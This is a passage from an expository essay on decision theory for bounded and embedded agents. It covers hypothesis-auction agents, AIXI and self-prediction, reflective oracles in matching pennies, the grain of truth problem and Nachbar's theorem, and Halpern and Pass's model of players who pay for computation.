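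In the construction, each agent estimates 50 cents and usually cooperates. On rare occasions, one of them tests every hypothesis that promises more than 50 cents, and the other happens to defect in those rounds. "Defect and get $1" then earns 20 cents every time the agent tries it, so its record falls far short of the promised $1. This resembles Troll Bridge, with an opponent that punishes only exploration. The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that two agents built independently would behave this way. Its only constraint on outcomes is that each player gets at least 20 cents on average, which rules out very little.

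### What it offers for a single decision

The agent never works out which option is best, and the model doesn't require assuming that it has. Nor does the agent decide how long to think, because every hypothesis must produce its answer within the time limit. A hypothesis may include any amount of reasoning about how to reason, but the agent judges it only by whether its recommendations bring the rewards it predicts. This stops the regress of decision procedures inside the agent in much the same way as bounded optimality does, with the advantage that a designer can build the agent by following an explicit procedure instead of having to find the best program.

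The designer still has to choose the time limit without help from the theory. A longer limit allows better hypotheses but requires more computation. The rewards don't account for that computation, so she has to know already when a digit is not worth computing.

She also chooses the order of the list, which can affect the agent's choices for a very long time. Suppose she moves the modest hypothesis from number 1 to number 1,000, which the theory's conditions also allow. The boastful one is still number 2 and wins the opening tie, and no other hypothesis bids. The modest hypothesis now receives a millionth of its former allowance. The boastful one still outbids it, even though it spends everything it has in each round, so the agent takes an empty envelope about 23,500 times in a row before it first finds 50 cents.

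The guarantees concern averages over an endless series, so no finite number of foolish choices violates them. An agent that faces Lipman's box once can do anything and still satisfy them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and say, without proving it, that no theory can tell people at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical inductors also lack a useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. For someone with one decision to make, such an estimate would be more useful than another theorem about the limit.

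Some later work tries other ways for an agent to reason about a world that contains it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies learning agents on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that can be wrong. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment but treats its own program as outside all of them. The most obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails, and the paper analyses how it fails.

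*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also has agents predict their own actions as part of the universe. This requires each agent to consider some universes that contain agents reasoning exactly as it does. Its predictions then depend on theirs, which depend on predictions of the same kind, and nothing guarantees in advance that any set of predictions is self-consistent.

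## Can agents model others as capable as themselves?

An agent can run into the same kind of contradiction when it tries to predict an opponent that reasons as it does. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano illustrate this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) with *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code.

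If two programs each run the other to see what it does before moving, neither ever moves. The first simulates the second, which is simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation ends.

No cleverer method could let each program predict the other correctly, however much time the programs have. Suppose one did, and the first program plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts the tails and so plays tails itself, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not help either. A program with this device can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another program that also has the device.

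The economist Ken Binmore wanted a theory of rational play to explain how players work out what to do, so in "Modeling Rational Players" (1987) he treated them as computing machines that exchange full descriptions of themselves before the game. In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he accepts that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly but says it cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

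Game theorists usually avoid the contradiction by letting the players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player plays heads half the time and can correctly predict that the other will do the same. But this doesn't meet Binmore's demand. If the opponent plays heads half the time, every way of playing wins half the time, so a player has no reason to choose heads with probability 1/2 rather than any other. The theorist worked out that number, but the theory doesn't explain how the players arrive at it.

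### Learners that leave each other out

Players might instead start out uncertain about each other and learn. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, learns in this way. It considers computable environments and gives more probability to those that a short program can produce. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as it gains experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It treats any opponents as part of the environment.

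A learner that could eventually predict every computable opponent would have to be uncomputable, as AIXI is. For any program that plays matching pennies as the first player without tossing coins, someone can write an opponent that runs the program on the moves so far and then plays the opposite. This opponent is computable, yet the program loses to it in every round and never learns to predict it.

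AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. When two AIXI agents meet, neither therefore has the other among the possibilities it considers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

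### A grain of truth

Such players need a *grain of truth* in their beliefs, a condition Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified in 1993. A player's beliefs meet this condition if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players are actually using.

A player can learn to predict her opponent even if she starts by giving his actual strategy only a small probability. Suppose the strategy involves no chance and she gives it a probability of 1/1,000. She then gives a probability of at least 1/1,000 to the whole series of moves she will see. Each time she gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the series so far falls by at least half. Ten such surprises would bring it below 1/1,000, so she can have at most nine, even if the game goes on forever. If she had given the strategy zero probability, she might go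 on being surprised indefinitely.

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see each other's moves, and always do what is best given their beliefs. They proved that if all the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

The condition is hard to meet because the opponent also chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, so the set of strategies that the players consider possible must include the best replies to beliefs about that same set. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set with this property.

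Small sets are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Include the strategy that never defects first. If a player is sure that her opponent will start defecting in round 10, she may do best to start in round 9, and the set contains a strategy that does so. Once either player has defected, her opponent will defect in every later round, so her best reply is to defect too, as every strategy in the set does.

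Leike and colleagues point out that adding *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. After both players have defected, a player may now do better by cooperating once in case the opponent copies that move, but no strategy in the enlarged set does this. Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no player can give each a positive probability.

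### Nachbar's theorem

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is widespread. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates his result for infinitely repeated games that meet two conditions. No player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, and a player can guarantee less by choosing first than by responding to the other's choice. Matching pennies meets both conditions, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defecting is always better within a round.

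In such a game, no set of strategies has all of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set includes simple variations on its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set includes a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
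- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Matching pennies shows roughly why these conditions conflict. Consistency lets the first player use a nearly best reply from the set. Purity ensures that the set contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves her strategy makes fairly often. Swapping heads and tails in that deterministic strategy gives one that the second player might use. The first player learns to predict this opponent, so she should soon match its moves almost every time. But the opponent always plays the opposite of a move that she makes fairly often, so she keeps losing too often for her strategy to be a nearly best reply.

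### An oracle that answers some questions at random

Fallenstein and colleagues give the players access to an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask the oracle whether a machine M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about its own output.

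Suppose a machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then contradicts the answer by outputting 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no".

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | "No" |
| 70% | 30% | "No" |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 0% | 100% | "Yes" |

An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong about this machine, but one that answers "yes" exactly half the time follows the rule. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow the rule for all machines at once. Their proof uses a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the theorem Garrabrant and colleagues used to set prices.

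In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the first player plays heads and q the probability that the second does. Each player describes to the oracle a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2,

and plays heads if the oracle answers that this is more than 1/2. For the first player, heads wins with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q, so the formula gives q. For the second player it gives 1 − p.

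If q were more than 1/2, the first player would always play heads. The second would then always play tails, so q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, the first player would always play tails and the second would always play heads, so q would be 1. Therefore q must be 1/2. The same reasoning shows p is 1/2 too. Each player consults the oracle only once, so neither has to simulate the other endlessly, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

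Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each has to keep left or right. Depending on the oracle, they both keep left, both keep right, or each pick a side at random and crash half the time. The players can reason about each other consistently, but the theory assumes the convention that coordinates them and doesn't explain it.

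### Bayesian players of equal power

The players in that result know each other's programs, but Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles for players who have to learn about their opponents. They consider the set of all strategies that a coin-tossing program can compute with a given reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. They prove that the set also includes a Bayesian player's best reply to its beliefs about which of these strategies its opponents use, which solves the grain of truth problem.

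The proof uses the oracle in two places. First, some programs run forever without choosing a move, so the probabilities of their moves add to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability consistently across all programs. Second, a player has to compare the values of two actions, and a program that can only approximate these values may never determine whether they are equal. The oracle always answers, and if it answers at random because the values are equal, either action is fine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if the environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

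This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the set lacks purity. A strategy can work through a list of all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round t, it asks which move program t is more likely to make, then makes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list. If one is number 40, it makes a move in round 40 that the list-based strategy never makes in that round. So no deterministic strategy in the set can stick to moves that the list-based strategy might make.

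Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a proof, showing that in a repeated game that all the players know, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs about this set eventually play much as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian too, as the earlier paper had claimed.

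Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. Suppose each payoff in matching pennies changes by a small random amount. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and after the change they almost never are, so she doesn't randomise. Her opponent must then either fail to predict her or miss the chance to exploit her. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's choices about the programs that never move can make the two values exactly equal. This saves their theorem, but it makes the players' randomising depend on an exact tie that the oracle arranges, which would be a strange explanation of why people vary their play.

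A grain of truth may also not be enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing it, or even that another player exists. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, although it could win them all by always playing heads. The second wins one-third and could also win every round. But each strongly believed from the start that it would probably never win again if it changed its pattern, so neither tries anything else.

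*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player picks one hypothesis about the environment at random, in line with its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then picks again. This makes it try enough actions to learn which ones work. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is making a nearly best reply tends to 1 in any computable game, even if the players don't know the game. The players may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

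### What equal footing requires

These results show that agents can reason about one another even if none is simpler than the rest. Each can treat the others as part of its environment, consider their actual strategies possible, and learn to predict them. But for equally capable agents to do this, they need far more computing power than any real agent has.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, though Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one *in the limit*. For every question, the program produces a series of provisional answers that converge to the oracle's, but nobody can tell how close the latest one is. At stage k, the program assigns each of the first k questions a probability of answering "yes", chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps to check that the answers don't break the rule. If it later finds that it cannot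 extend a list of answers to the next question, it goes back and tries another. It has only finitely many lists to try at each stage, so each answer eventually converges.

Even for ten questions, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, although the program does not have to try them all. A real player would also have to stop the search at some point and act on answers that might still change, and the theory does not specify when to stop.

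A player with the oracle itself is still omniscient about ordinary calculations. To find out whether the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, the player describes a machine that computes the digit and outputs 1 if the digit is 1, then asks the oracle whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer correctly, so the player knows what is in Lipman's box without calculating the digit. The oracle's random answers remove the contradictions that omniscience would create among agents who predict each other, but they do not represent an agent that hasn't had time to think. The auction-based agents of Oesterheld and colleagues need only ordinary computing power, but the results about how they play against each other are much weaker.

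The players also have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It makes more sense for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and they use the oracle for such an agent. The agent predicts its later actions from what it has learned about itself, rather than planning them, and then picks the best action now. They compare it to people, who make plans without knowing whether they will follow them.

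*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles to ensure that agents who predict themselves and each other have consistent predictions available. But agents that can model each other equally well may still disagree about what it is rational to do. When two copies of Fallenstein and colleagues' agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, both defect because they follow causal decision theory. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* follow evidential decision theory, so they can cooperate. They also tend to expect others to resemble them, because a world with two similar programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

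### Players who pay for their programs

Another way to put players on an equal footing is to have them all use ordinary programs and prefer programs that need less computation. Ariel Rubinstein proposed a model of this kind in 1986. Each player chooses a *finite automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and prefers automata with fewer states.

A preference for machines with fewer states changes which strategies are stable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a machine that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If both players use this machine, they always cooperate and never use the second state. Each would therefore prefer a one-state machine that always cooperates. But once one player switches, that player can no longer punish defection, so the other does better by defecting.

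In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let players choose any program, with a cost that can depend on both the program and its input. For example, a player is given a large odd number. The player can take $1, or say whether the number is prime and win $2 if right or lose $1,000 if wrong. Under standard theory, the player works out the answer however long the number is. In Halpern and Pass's model, the player takes the $1 when the calculation would cost more than the extra dollar.

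Small costs can also make cooperation stable. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other loses 5. Standard theory predicts that both will always defect. In the last round, cooperating can't influence later play, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and so on back to the first round.

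Suppose that tit for tat carries no penalty, because the game shows each player the opponent's last move, but a program that remembers anything else loses points. Without the penalty, the best reply to tit for tat would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points. But the player has to count the rounds to know which is the last. If each round is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before and there are 50 rounds, those 2 points are worth only about 0.01 at the start, so a memory penalty of 0.011 points is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing people how many rounds remain. If people then defect more, the effort of counting may have been part of what kept them cooperating.

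### When randomising costs more

Subtracting points for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie scores 0. Halpern and Pass then subtract 1 point from a player whose program always makes the same move and 2 from a player whose program randomises.

| Player's program | Opponent's program | Average winnings | Cost | Total |
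| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances of each move | Equal chances of each move | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Always rock | Equal chances of each move | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Always paper | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always rock | Always paper | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Whatever the opponent does, some single move wins at least as much on average as randomising does, and it costs less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if each player always makes one fixed move, at least one of them could gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if randomising costs only slightly more than making a fixed move.

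The same problem can arise even if randomising does not itself lower a player's payoff. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and each further step lowers the payoff. With at most T tosses of a fair coin, a program can make a move with probability m/2ᵀ for some whole number m, which never equals 1/3. But it can get very close. It tosses the coin twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails, it tries again. If it stops after 10,000 tails and plays rock, the error is far too small to notice. So there is an ε-Nash equilibrium with a tiny ε, which is probably good enough for economics.

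Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players are not penalised for computation, there are finitely many possible moves and pieces of private information, and the payoffs and probabilities are computable. They also find natural conditions that guarantee an equilibrium when players are penalised for computation, such as letting them randomise without penalty.

In practice a player may need only to look random to an opponent with limited computing power. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be truly random. Halpern and Pass explain how this could be an equilibrium. The server uses a method that takes little computation and has a pattern that is hard to detect, and the receiver doesn't try to detect it because the effort would outweigh the benefit. Computer scientists use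 *pseudorandom generators* in the same way, stretching a short random string into a long one that no observer within a given computing limit can predict much better than by guessing. The players' limits thus help make them unpredictable without a reflective oracle. But the known generators depend on unproved conjectures, such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

### Who chooses the programs?

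In all these games, the players' payoffs account for the effort of running a program but not the effort of finding it. Halpern and Pass explicitly assume that the players already know how much effort each program takes and which is best for them. They think this is appropriate for players with enough experience of the game. For other players, the assumption ignores the effort of choosing a decision procedure, which is the same omission that started the regress. The choice is harder here because the best program depends on the programs that the other players choose. Even when running a program takes no effort, an equilibrium can be hard to compute and a best reply can be uncomputable. Rubinstein similarly complains that solutions in game theory implicitly assume that people already know which equilibrium prevails. He wanted models in which people spend most of their effort working this out.

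Halpern and Pass can include the cost of looking for a better program in the cost of switching to it. Any computable set of strategies then becomes an equilibrium if switching costs enough, so the model explains little unless an economist can measure those costs. They think the idea is more useful to a designer. Someone who publishes a program for secure communication, for example, can make it free to download, while anyone who wants a different program has to write one. The designer then has to find a program that nobody could improve on by more than the cost of writing another. Users can run it without working out the equilibrium, but to know they have no reason to switch, they have to trust the designer's calculation or repeat it.
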